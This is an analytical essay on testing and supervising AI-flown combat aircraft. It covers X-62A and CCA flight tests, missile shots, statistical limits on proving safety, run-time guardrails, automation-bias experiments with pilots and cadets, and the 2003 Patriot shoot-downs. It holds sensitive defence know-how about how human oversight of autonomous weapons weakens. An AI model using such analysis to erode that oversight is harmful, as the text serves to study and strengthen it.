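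An Air Force test pilot wrote in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that X-62A flights still lacked real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents, among other things. The Test Pilot School began to address the lack of real sensors in April 2026, when an agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept an airborne target, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* that the jet made 27 such intercepts over eight flights.

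By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot aboard who could take over by flipping a switch. The aircraft will test several agents in flight at once. In an announcement by DARPA (2026), Brigadier General James Valpiani, the programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI in the confusion of war. His admission deserves some weight because he has every reason to want the programme to succeed.

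### CCA flights and missile shots

General Atomics' YFQ-42A began test flights in August 2025, and the YFQ-44A followed on 31 October with its preplanned first flight.

Turkey and Australia fired air-to-air missiles from uncrewed jets before the United States did. A Turkish Kizilelma fired one in late November 2025. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026), an Australian MQ-28, made by Boeing, destroyed a real target drone on 9 December with an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range missile. The article does not say who ordered either shot or what the software decided.

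Collins' mission autonomy software controlled the YFQ-42A for more than four hours, carrying out commands from a ground operator, on a flight that the Air Force announced in February 2026. In a test that month, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone against simulated threats, and the drone's software used its onboard sensors to coordinate manoeuvres. Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) relies on a release from General Atomics, whose president called the mission's execution flawless.

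General Atomics' CCA stopped flying for a month after one crashed in April 2026, but the other programmes moved into exercises. The MQ-28 flew with F-35s, F-15EXs and radar aircraft in Valiant Shield, a large Pacific exercise, from 22 June to 1 July. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* quotes a Boeing executive who said the company had proven the aircraft "combat capable", but gives no results from the missions. At Creech Air Force Base in July, much of the work with YFQ-44As took place on the ground, where airmen practised refuelling the jets, loading inert missiles and relaunching the aircraft. The jets also flew near crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios while the Air Force's operational testers collected data, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*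 (2026).

Crewed fighters also began flying alongside both American CCAs that summer, but their pilots did not control the drones (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). Such flights can show that two aircraft can share airspace, which is necessary for teaming but much easier than fighting together.

The division of work between software and operator was clearer in the YFQ-44A's missile shot on 15 July. An Anduril vice-president quoted by La Nouvelle Tribune said the company's software found the target, an operator ordered the attack and the aircraft fired. The missile was a real but inert AIM-120 and the target existed only as data, according to Stassis (2026) in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. The shot is good evidence that the jet can release a missile on command. It can't show whether the jet's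 own sensors and software would find a hostile aircraft in a crowded sky, or tell it from a friendly one.

In early October an F-22 pilot directed a CCA in flight for the first time, while the YFQ-44A's software worked out the details of simulated combat tasks. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or which company's autonomy software was aboard. The test's success is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the tasks were. The pilot also directed only one CCA, whereas the Air Force expects one pilot to lead several at once.

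The YFQ-42A fired its own AIM-120 in November, from an internal bay that helps keep the aircraft hard to detect on radar. Earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the target was again digital. CCA policy reserved the decision to fire for an operator.

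Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida in December 2026, is the first attempt to use CCAs in a large mixed force. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise* reports that the Air Force sent two CCAs of each type. It also quotes an officer from the unit that develops CCA tactics, who said in September that the service had "not yet done" a large exercise with CCAs "for real". The force is meant to find and track a threat, confirm that it is a valid target, choose which aircraft should attack and complete the engagement, with human authorisation where required. La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) lists F-16s, F-22s and F-35s among the crewed aircraft. Even a complete success would involve only four CCAs, a few days of flying and opponents who follow exercise rules.

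### An unexpected turn

A test pilot's article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, describes the first live flight of the CCA programme's shared autonomy core aboard one of its aircraft. The agent had to hold an altitude and a speed while staying inside a marked area. It only had to work out which way to turn, which a human or an ordinary autopilot could do easily. The aircraft made what the pilot calls an "inappropriate turn". The pilot, who was there to take over if necessary, ordered it onto a preplanned heading because another unexpected turn might have caused a mid-air collision.

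With older aircraft, crews could usually treat a surprise as a malfunction, because engineers had written down in advance what the machine would do. The pilot doesn't assume the same of agents, because an agent may find a solution its operator hadn't thought of, so its behaviour can be unexpected and still correct. If part of a patrol area closes, for example, a human might follow the new boundary while an agent cuts the corner to cover more ground. The article proposes a manual to help operators tell good surprises from bad ones.

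Test results are also harder to interpret when pilots override every manoeuvre that surprises them, because they will sometimes stop a sound one and nobody will find out how it would have ended. Counting each override as a failure may make the agent look worse than it is, but if testers leave overrides out, an agent that a pilot repeatedly rescues can have a perfect record. A useful test report would give the number of overrides and the result of replaying each situation in a simulator without the override.

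### Simulated battles with and without CCAs

Kendall made a much stronger claim for CCAs in July 2026 at an event held by the Mitchell Institute, which studies air power. Military Times reported him saying that in simulations the side with CCAs was "beating the crap out of the guys without them" and losing no crewed fighters. In these simulations, people sit in mock cockpits, see simulated threats and friendly aircraft, and fight a battle together. Kendall thinks simulations are the best way to learn how to use CCAs, because crews can run far more trials in them than in real flights.

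To check the claim, analysts would need the number of battles, the forces on each side and the losses of both CCAs and crewed jets. A side that receives CCAs on top of its usual fighters should do better simply because it has more aircraft and missiles. A fairer comparison would spend the same money on extra crewed fighters for the other side. The players opposing the CCAs would also need time to adapt, since a tactic that works in the first ten battles may fail once the enemy learns to jam the links or ignore decoys.

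The simulated CCAs may be the weakest part. If programmers assume that each jet keeps its link, identifies targets correctly and never turns the wrong way, the battles test a perfect CCA. Analysts could rerun them with several failure rates to see when the advantage disappears. Even a sound result would show more about the value of the force than about whether the agent can be trusted, because a CCA with rather poor software could still help win a battle by drawing enemy missiles away from the pilot it accompanies.

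Kendall also wants CCAs in Red Flag, the Air Force's main air combat exercise, and worries that the service will use early setbacks as an excuse to back away from them. That concern is reasonable, but it is also a reason to decide beforehand which results would be only setbacks and which would be evidence against the aircraft.

### How many hours without a loss are enough

Suppose a fleet loses aircraft at random, at a constant rate of r per flight hour. The chance of flying n hours with no loss is then e^(−rn). Setting that chance at 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the loss rate. If the true rate were higher, the fleet would fly n hours without a loss less than one time in twenty.

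To show a loss rate below 2 per 100,000 hours, for example, a fleet would have to fly 150,000 hours (3 ÷ 0.00002) without a loss. That would take 7.5 years at 20,000 hours a year, or 40 hours a year for each of the 500 CCAs that the Air Force wants by 2032. Any losses during the trial would lengthen it considerably.

| Losses during the trial | Hours needed to show fewer than 2 per 100,000 | Years at 20,000 fleet hours a year |
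|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 237,000 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 315,000 | 15.7 |

Allvin expected a class of CCAs to be outdated after about a decade. On these figures, even a fleet with no losses would have about two and a half years of service left by the time it was shown to be safe enough. A fleet with a true rate of 1 loss per 100,000 hours, half the maximum allowed, would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by flying 150,000 hours without a loss.

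The same reasoning applies to events other than crashes. The two American CCA types have each successfully fired a missile in a publicised test. If one treats them as a single system, two successes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. Flight hours are the wrong unit for decisions about targets, because a jet could fly for months without facing such a decision. Showing that software misidentifies fewer than 1 target in 1,000 would take about 3,000 correct identifications in a row, in conditions that resemble combat.

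### When the software or the enemy changes

The calculation assumes that the aircraft flying next year is the same as the one that logged the hours. If the Air Force updated the agent every month and restarted the count each time, a fleet flying 20,000 hours a year would log about 1,700 hours per version. A month without losses would then give an upper bound of about 180 losses per 100,000 hours, 90 times the target.

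Discarding all earlier flight hours when the mission software changes would usually be too strict, because the engine and airframe are unchanged and those hours still count as evidence about them. The common government standard for CCA software makes it easier to defend treating the two separately, since it separates mission autonomy from the vehicle. Correcting one fixed rule may affect only a few situations, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations that the engineers never meant to alter. After retraining, most of the old hours are weak evidence of what the agent will decide, though they still provide a useful list of situations to test again.

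A new enemy tactic can make old evidence less relevant even if the software hasn't changed. Suppose that only 1% of the 150,000 hours involved heavy jamming. That leaves 1,500 hours, and with no losses in that time, the upper bound under jamming is 200 losses per 100,000 hours, a hundred times the bound for the whole record. If the enemy starts jamming every day, the bound under jamming is the one that matters to a pilot flying beside the jet. An enemy will also look for the conditions in which the software does worst, but the formula applies only if future flights meet the same mix of conditions as past ones.

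The War on the Rocks article adds that testers cannot reliably tell from a mission's name whether conditions have changed. An agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a different mission in a rectangle than to the same mission in an area of another shape. Testers would therefore have to compare the inputs the agent will receive with those it received in training.

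### Getting more from fewer hours

In regression tests, engineers run a new version of the software through situations that the old version handled and look for anything that got worse. Computers can do this overnight, and the tests are good at catching old mistakes that return. But the new version of an agent may solve the same problem by a different route, so a test that requires an identical path will reject good changes. It makes more sense to test whether the jet stayed in its permitted area, kept its distance and followed its orders. Regression tests still only cover situations that someone thought to include.

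Simulation can test an agent in many more situations than flight tests can. Kendall recalled that after each flight, the X-62A's testers would run a million simulations overnight, adjust the software and fly again the next day. A million runs without a failure would put the upper bound at about 3 failures per million, but only inside the simulator. Flight tests can then measure how closely the simulator matches reality, which takes far fewer hours than waiting for rare crashes. The Aviationist (2026) reports that in another X-62A project, Lockheed Martin used billions of simulated missions to train an agent to evade missiles, and had students assess software that monitors how closely an agent's flying matches its simulated performance. A simulator that closely matches ordinary flight may still represent an enemy's jammer poorly.

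Run-time safety limits instead restrict what any version of the agent can do. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, Guardrails, on the X-62A. Guardrails repeatedly calculates what would happen if the jet began a preset recovery manoeuvre at that moment. While the jet is far from any limit, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the jet nears a limit, the system mixes in more of the recovery manoeuvre, and in the extreme case it flies that manoeuvre alone. This transition is more gradual than a safety trip, which takes control away all at once.

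Over five flights in September 2024, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force that a safety system was enforcing. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. The jet stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, although it bobbed near them when the pilot kept pushing. It exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because the system relied on a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The mathematical guarantee of safety depends on the same model. With only 14 attempts, all successful, the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The system was also supervising a human rather than an AI agent.

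The main advantage for a force that keeps changing its software is that the safety system can stay the same. Suppose a new agent heads for a dangerous limit once every 100 hours, and the system fails to stop it at most once in 1,000 times. The agent would then breach a limit at most once per 100,000 hours. Showing the 1-in-1,000 figure takes about 3,000 interventions without a failure, and testers can provoke these. The pilot made several attempts in a single 10-minute test, so 3,000 might take a few hundred flight hours instead of 150,000. This works only if the provoked situations resemble the ones agents get into by themselves, and it leaves out crashes with other causes, such as engine failure.

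A fixed floor or boundary is also easier to enforce than a safe distance from a manoeuvring partner. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes plans for a test closer to what a mixed force needs. A neural network would bring an autonomous wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft, while a separate safety system monitored both and intervened to prevent a collision. The planners were considering test aircraft that carry a safety pilot, who could take control at any time.

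Limits on targeting are harder to write. Software can block a shot outside an approved area, but the area's boundary doesn't establish whether an aircraft inside it is hostile. Under current CCA policy, an operator makes that judgment and may have a few seconds to do so while flying another jet.

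## Experiments and surveys on how operators supervise machines

CCA policy leaves the decision to fire with a person, but this is no safeguard if that person approves whatever the software suggests. Psychologists call this error automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting sound advice. It can also lead to deaths, for example when an operator dismisses a correct warning that an aircraft is friendly. Researchers measure both errors by giving people advice from a machine, making some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow it. Few of the people tested were fighter pilots, and none of the tests took place in combat.

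### Following a machine's advice

The largest such experiment involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed people pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds per picture and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most of these harder rounds, an adviser gave a second opinion after they answered, and they could change their answer. Some were told that the adviser was a human analyst and others that it was an AI algorithm, either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right.

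Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because complete novices would be wary and experts would know its limits. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single score. After adjustment for other differences, people with the lowest scores changed their answer on an AI's advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with scores in between and fell to 16% among those with the highest scores.

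Few people had scores high enough to test the last part of that curve. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both AI quiz questions correctly. The model's coefficients imply that switching peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. In the model, then, more background in AI went with more switching for most people, although the raw averages peak earlier. A short course on AI could therefore make a crew more inclined to follow the software.

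Changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, since about half the advice was correct. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at whether people changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people judge when to follow its advice, even where it does little to reduce how often they follow it.

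In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials in these rounds, including trials with correct advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the comparison group (15.0% to 21.3%).

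The cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when it was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was equally likely to be wrong under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to what they had been told about the adviser rather than to how it performed. In service, crews who did the same would have well-calibrated trust only if the test reports they received were accurate.

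Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. This probably overstates algorithm aversion, because many of the "rejections" seem to be cases in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. AI advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received it about 524 times. The comparison uses 516 trials, close to that total, even though only about half of the advice should have contradicted the cadet's first answer.

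Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove military training made the cadets resist bad advice. West Point selects its students, and the public took the test three years earlier, before AI chatbots were common. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice against the public's 52%, although the adjusted estimates allow for that.

The design may also make people look more independent than they would be at work, because every participant gave an answer before seeing the advice. An operator whose screen already labels an aircraft "hostile" has no first answer to defend. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. A pilot could make this error if a CCA failed to report an approaching fighter.

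### Trust during a mission

A pilot works with the same software for a whole mission, so trust has time to grow or fall. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, studied this with 14 military pilots and 14 novices. Each participant directed four simulated CCAs from a tablet in an F-16 simulator. In four missions of up to 15 minutes, the CCAs' combined sensors rated five possible air-defence sites as real targets or decoys, and the experimenters made some of the ratings misleading. Participants could check a rating against the readings from individual aircraft. After each decision they received a report on whether they had been right, and they rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout.

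Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the advice was good or started well, and 2.37 in the two where it was bad or started badly. The effect was large, with the quality of the advice accounting for nearly half of the variation that other factors did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.46). Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more sites correctly when the advice was good.

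Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy set people's trust, because a change in accuracy partway through a mission did not shift it significantly. If so, a CCA that does well on the way to the target might keep its pilot's trust after jamming has degraded its sensors. However, the first three of a mission's five recommendations were also the majority, so people may have been responding to how much of the advice was good rather than to when it came. The conclusion also depends on the paper's text being right about the third mission, where the advice is described as going from good to bad but is listed in the design table as bad throughout.

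The frequent reports also made trust easier to calibrate than it would be in war, where a pilot may never learn whether a missile hit a radar or a decoy. CAE, the training and simulation company that employs both researchers, paid for the study.

### Measuring trust in the air

People in a simulator know that they can't crash, so ACE, the programme behind the X-62A's dogfights, also studied trust in flight. Air Force test pilots flew L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. DARPA described these responses as clues to whether a pilot trusted the AI. The Test Pilot School held a simulator event on trust in January 2023 and planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A.

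How often a pilot checks the software and how fast the pilot's heart beats are indirect signs of trust. A pilot who seldom checks the software may trust it, or may be too busy to look. A fast heartbeat could come from distrust or from a hard turn. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) leaves such measures out of its analysis of trust because they reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

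Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, describe an experiment that DARPA partly funded through ACE. During live combat manoeuvres, pilots worked on tasks other than flying while the researchers recorded their gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust. When the pilots had a system designed to help them divide their attention between the software and everything else, their performance and trust rose and their workload fell.

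The agents in this experiment were only "simulated to be in control" of the aircraft, so the flights are evidence about how pilots share their attention in a real cockpit, but not about how they respond when a trained agent does something odd. Higher trust is an improvement only if the software is trustworthy. To show that the system calibrates trust, researchers would have to test it with a good agent and a poor one, and find that trust rises for the first and falls for the second.

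### Stated trust and actual reliance

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American ground controllers, who direct air strikes close to friendly troops, and found that they preferred crewed aircraft to uncrewed ones. The controllers' opinion carries weight because a stray bomb could land on them. But people remotely flew and aimed the uncrewed aircraft the controllers knew, so their preference may reflect worries about radio links, or a wish for a pilot who shares the danger, more than any view of AI.

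Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed American cadets about the use of AI in future wars. Lushenko later ran a conjoint experiment in the US military. In this type of survey, respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can tell which features affect their answers. According to Kahn and colleagues, the respondents in these studies trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

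The West Point cadets of 2025 had similarly mixed views. Their net agreement (the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed) that AI has many beneficial uses was 87.7%, compared with 72.5% in the young public sample. Net agreement that AI is dangerous was also higher among cadets (36.2% against 16.2%). Cadets leaned slightly against the view that AI is more accurate than humans (−6.9%), while the public sample leaned towards it (26.6%).

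The two groups had almost the same trust score when these answers were combined, 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public. Yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Attitudes to AI also did not significantly predict who would be misled. However, Horowitz and Kahn report that more trusting people relied more on AI in the full sample of 9,000, so attitudes may have an effect too small to detect in a few hundred people.

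Ranes and colleagues compared stated trust with behaviour in 17 US Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. The aviators managed four simulated flying tasks at once in five-minute trials and could hand any of them to automation, which was about 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. Neither their general attitude to automation nor their trust rating after each trial predicted how long they kept it switched on. They also used it about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%.

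The type of task made more difference. Aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. When the computer prompted them to use automation, they were more likely to agree if their workload was high. A pilot overwhelmed in combat might likewise accept a recommendation they would have questioned on a quiet day.

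With only 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so Ranes and colleagues could have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Five minutes may also be too short to notice the difference between 70% and 90%. The aviators were not necessarily wrong to use the automation so freely, because each additional 10% of the time with it on went with a gain of about one point in task score. It didn't make the work feel any easier, though.

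Scielzo and Lin's results also depend on how they asked about trust. The trust ratings that participants gave during a mission had no significant relationship with performance, but their answers to a questionnaire afterward correlated significantly with correct identifications (0.41) and with following the system's advice (0.48). By then participants knew how the mission had gone, so their success may have produced the trust.

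*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues) reports that the Pentagon started a centre for measuring calibrated trust in 2023, and that an Army laboratory took on developing standards for AI-enabled weapons. A useful standard would require testers to record how often operators follow the system when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. A squadron's average trust score can't replace those two numbers, because it doesn't show whether operators trusted the system when it was right or when it was wrong.

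### How many aircraft one pilot can supervise

Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, argued in 2022 that the effectiveness of CCAs would depend more on how well they worked with people than on their weapons and sensors. She wanted developers to make sure directing CCAs did not overwhelm the pilot, according to Losey (2022), in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*.

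Fan-out is the number of uncrewed vehicles that one person can supervise at an acceptable standard. A rough estimate uses the time a vehicle can work alone before it needs attention (NT) and the time each intervention takes (IT). While one vehicle works alone, the supervisor can attend to NT/IT others, so fan-out is NT/IT + 1, counting the first vehicle.

If each vehicle can manage alone for 90 seconds and each intervention takes 15 seconds, one person can supervise 90/15 + 1 = 7 vehicles. But a supervisor returning to a vehicle has to work out where it is and what it has been doing. If that adds 10 seconds to every intervention, the result falls to 90/25 + 1 = 4.6, so one person can supervise only four vehicles.

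This assumes the supervisor has nothing else to do. A fighter pilot also has to fly, use the radio and avoid being shot down. If only half the pilot's attention is free for the CCAs, fan-out halves, and the aircraft would have to manage alone for much longer to restore it. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, writes that people have proposed between three and eight CCAs per crewed fighter, but that the Air Force's current expectation is unclear.

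| Time per intervention | Pilot's attention available | CCAs one pilot can supervise if each works alone for 90 seconds | Time alone needed for 3 CCAs | Time alone needed for 8 CCAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | All | 7 | 30 seconds | 105 seconds |
| 15 seconds | Half | 3 | 75 seconds | 225 seconds |
| 25 seconds | All | 4 | 50 seconds | 175 seconds |
| 25 seconds | Half | 2 | 125 seconds | 375 seconds |

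If a pilot can give eight CCAs half of his or her attention and each intervention takes 25 seconds, each aircraft would have to work alone for more than six minutes between interventions. That may be easy on the way to a patrol area but impossible during combat. A pilot could supervise more aircraft by giving a single order to a group of four. But under the present rule on weapons, someone has to approve each attack, and that takes time however the aircraft are grouped.

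The formula also treats requests for attention as if they arrived one at a time. If four CCAs need a decision at the same moment and each decision takes 25 seconds, the last aircraft waits 75 seconds. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour, as the X-62A and its opponent did, would cover 25 miles in that time.

Scielzo and Lin's participants each handled four CCAs while flying, which suggests that the lower end of the proposed range is manageable when little is happening. They had only five sites to judge in up to 15 minutes. Scielzo and Lin added hostile boats for them to avoid in some missions, but acknowledge that this may not have been demanding enough to test the effect of workload.

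Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He wants an interface as simple as a phone's, so that a pilot in combat can make a largely intuitive decision about what to shoot. Such an interface would shorten each intervention and so raise fan-out, but it might also hide details that the pilot needs to spot a mistake. Scielzo and Lin's participants could catch a misleading rating by checking the separate sensor readings, but a pilot supervising eight aircraft doesn't have time to do that.

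### Why better machines weaken human backup

Suppose software misidentifies 1 target in 1,000 and its supervisor catches 70% of the errors. Three errors in every 10,000 identifications get through. Engineers then improve the software until it misidentifies only 1 target in 10,000. Because the supervisor now rarely sees an error, they pay less attention and catch only 20% of them. The number of errors that get through still falls by almost three-quarters, to 0.8 in every 10,000 identifications, although the supervisor catches a smaller share.

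These numbers are invented, but evidence supports the direction of the effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Better software also gives people less practice at catching errors. A supervisor who checks 20 identifications a day would see an error about every 50 working days with the first version and every 500 with the second.

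If engineers cut the machine's original error rate tenfold, the team is safer on average than before even if the supervisor stops catching errors, because only 1 error in 10,000 would get through. But if they only halve the rate, to 5 in 10,000, the team becomes less safe than before once the supervisor catches fewer than 40% of errors.

Averages also hide the conditions in which people most need a backup. Suppose heavy jamming makes either version of the software misidentify 1 target in 100. A supervisor who catches 70% of these errors lets through 30 in every 10,000 identifications, while one who has slipped to 20% lets through 80. If more than about 4% of identifications happened under such jamming, the older software with its more alert supervisor would be safer overall. A force could miss this in years of peacetime flying. Critics of human backup often cite a wartime example, the Patriot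 missile crews of 2003, who had come to depend on automatic settings.

Supervisors of very reliable machines are hard to study because researchers need errors to occur often enough to count. About half of the advice in the aircraft-identification experiments was wrong. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots monitored four simulated CCAs at a time for errors. One of the aircraft was unreliable in four of the six scenarios. Such frequent faults give pilots good reason to stay alert, so their performance is weak evidence of how a pilot who meets a faulty aircraft once every 500 days would perform.

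Trainers could address the problem by planting errors in exercises without identifying them to the operators. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Planted errors would keep operators in practice and let trainers measure how many they catch. Fifty planted errors would be enough to estimate a 70% catch rate to within about 13 percentage points. They would have to resemble the software's real errors, though, or operators would learn to find only the planted ones.

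### What decades of use could change

The worry that operators will lose manual skill comes mainly from civil aviation, where airline pilots who leave most of a flight to the autopilot get little practice at flying by hand. Applying it to CCAs is an inference, because they have not yet entered operational service and no one has spent years directing them. A fighter pilot directing CCAs still flies a jet every day, so the skills more at risk are those the CCAs' software takes over, such as interpreting their sensor readings and telling targets from decoys.

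Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests why losing those skills could matter. People who got every practice picture right changed their answer on an AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right. The best performers also followed a well-tested AI more often than an untested one (about 20% against 16%), while the worst followed both at similar rates. Being able to do a task seems to help people judge when a machine can do it. However, the experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show that someone whose skill fades over the years becomes more credulous.

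The pilot's job is already changing. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, the test pilot's account of a CCA's unexpected turn, Search (2026) writes that a single keystroke changed his job from pilot to something like a dog handler. New Atlas' *US Navy seeks new tactics for combat drone era* describes future fighter pilots as mission commanders more than dogfighters. It also describes a Navy simulator in which pilots can fly far more sorties in a week than they could in a year on live ranges. That should leave enough time to practise without AI, provided that instructors set some aside.

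Recruits who have never worked without AI would have no earlier skill to lose. The closest group anyone has tested is the cadets, whom Kahn and colleagues call "AI natives". The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but they had learned to recognise the aircraft without help and had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. A recruit who learns the job with the AI's answer already on the screen may never form an independent answer.

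Age alone is a poor predictor of who will trust a machine too much. In Scielzo and Lin's study, the pilots, who averaged 50 years old, reported a greater general tendency to trust technology than the novices, who averaged 33 (3.96 against 3.58 on a five-point scale). Flying experience could explain that difference as easily as age. An air force could test the effects of early dependence on AI by training some recruits with it and others without it for their first few months, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

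Trust could also outlast the software version that earned it. Researchers have measured something like this only over minutes, in Scielzo and Lin's missions, where trust did not shift significantly when accuracy changed. Trust did start afresh with each new mission, but Scielzo and Lin suspect this was because the system was so unpredictable, and that a consistently good one would leave a more lasting impression. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) covers a longer period, tracing the trust of the people who tested a two-seat light aircraft that could fly with or without a pilot aboard. The testers made those flights to develop and demonstrate the software, and the flights were analysed for trust only later, so growing trust is hard to separate from improving software.

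Pilots' trust in an old version of the software might survive an update that makes it less reliable. Suppose a pilot sees a CCA carry out 20 tasks a month, and an update cuts its success rate from 99% to 97%, tripling its failure rate. The chance that the pilot sees no failure in the first month is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54%. More than half of the pilots would therefore have no reason to change their minds that month.

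If a squadron of 20 pilots pooled its records, it would see about 12 failures that month instead of the usual 4, enough to raise suspicion. But someone must collect the records after the software enters service, and the Government Accountability Office's small survey suggests this isn't guaranteed.

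## Accident investigations and combat experience

Pooled records can show a squadron that its software has become less reliable, but not why. Accident investigators look for the reason in wreckage, recorded data and witness statements. Their reports also describe conditions that experimenters can't easily create, such as missing equipment and real danger. One of the most relevant cases for CCAs dates from 2003, when American missile crews were supervising software that identified targets while friendly crewed aircraft made thousands of flights overhead. Within two weeks the crews had shot down two of those aircraft.

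### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. The computer in a battery's control station tracks whatever the radar detects and classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile. Operators see the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

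In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft don't fly that high, but many fly in the lower airspace that Patriot guards. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an interception, so crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley heard of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but he thinks the Army came out of it overconfident in the system.

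Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The Patriot battery had been watching for ballistic missiles. Its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. No answer came, and the Patriot crew fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, states that the crew had about a minute to decide and complied with their rules for self-defence.

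The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and a descending Tornado met them. Programmers had based the criteria on the many missile types available worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF should still have prevented the attack. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. They thought the most likely cause was a power failure with no cockpit warning. Aircrew had a procedure for returning without IFF, but could follow it only if they knew the IFF had failed.

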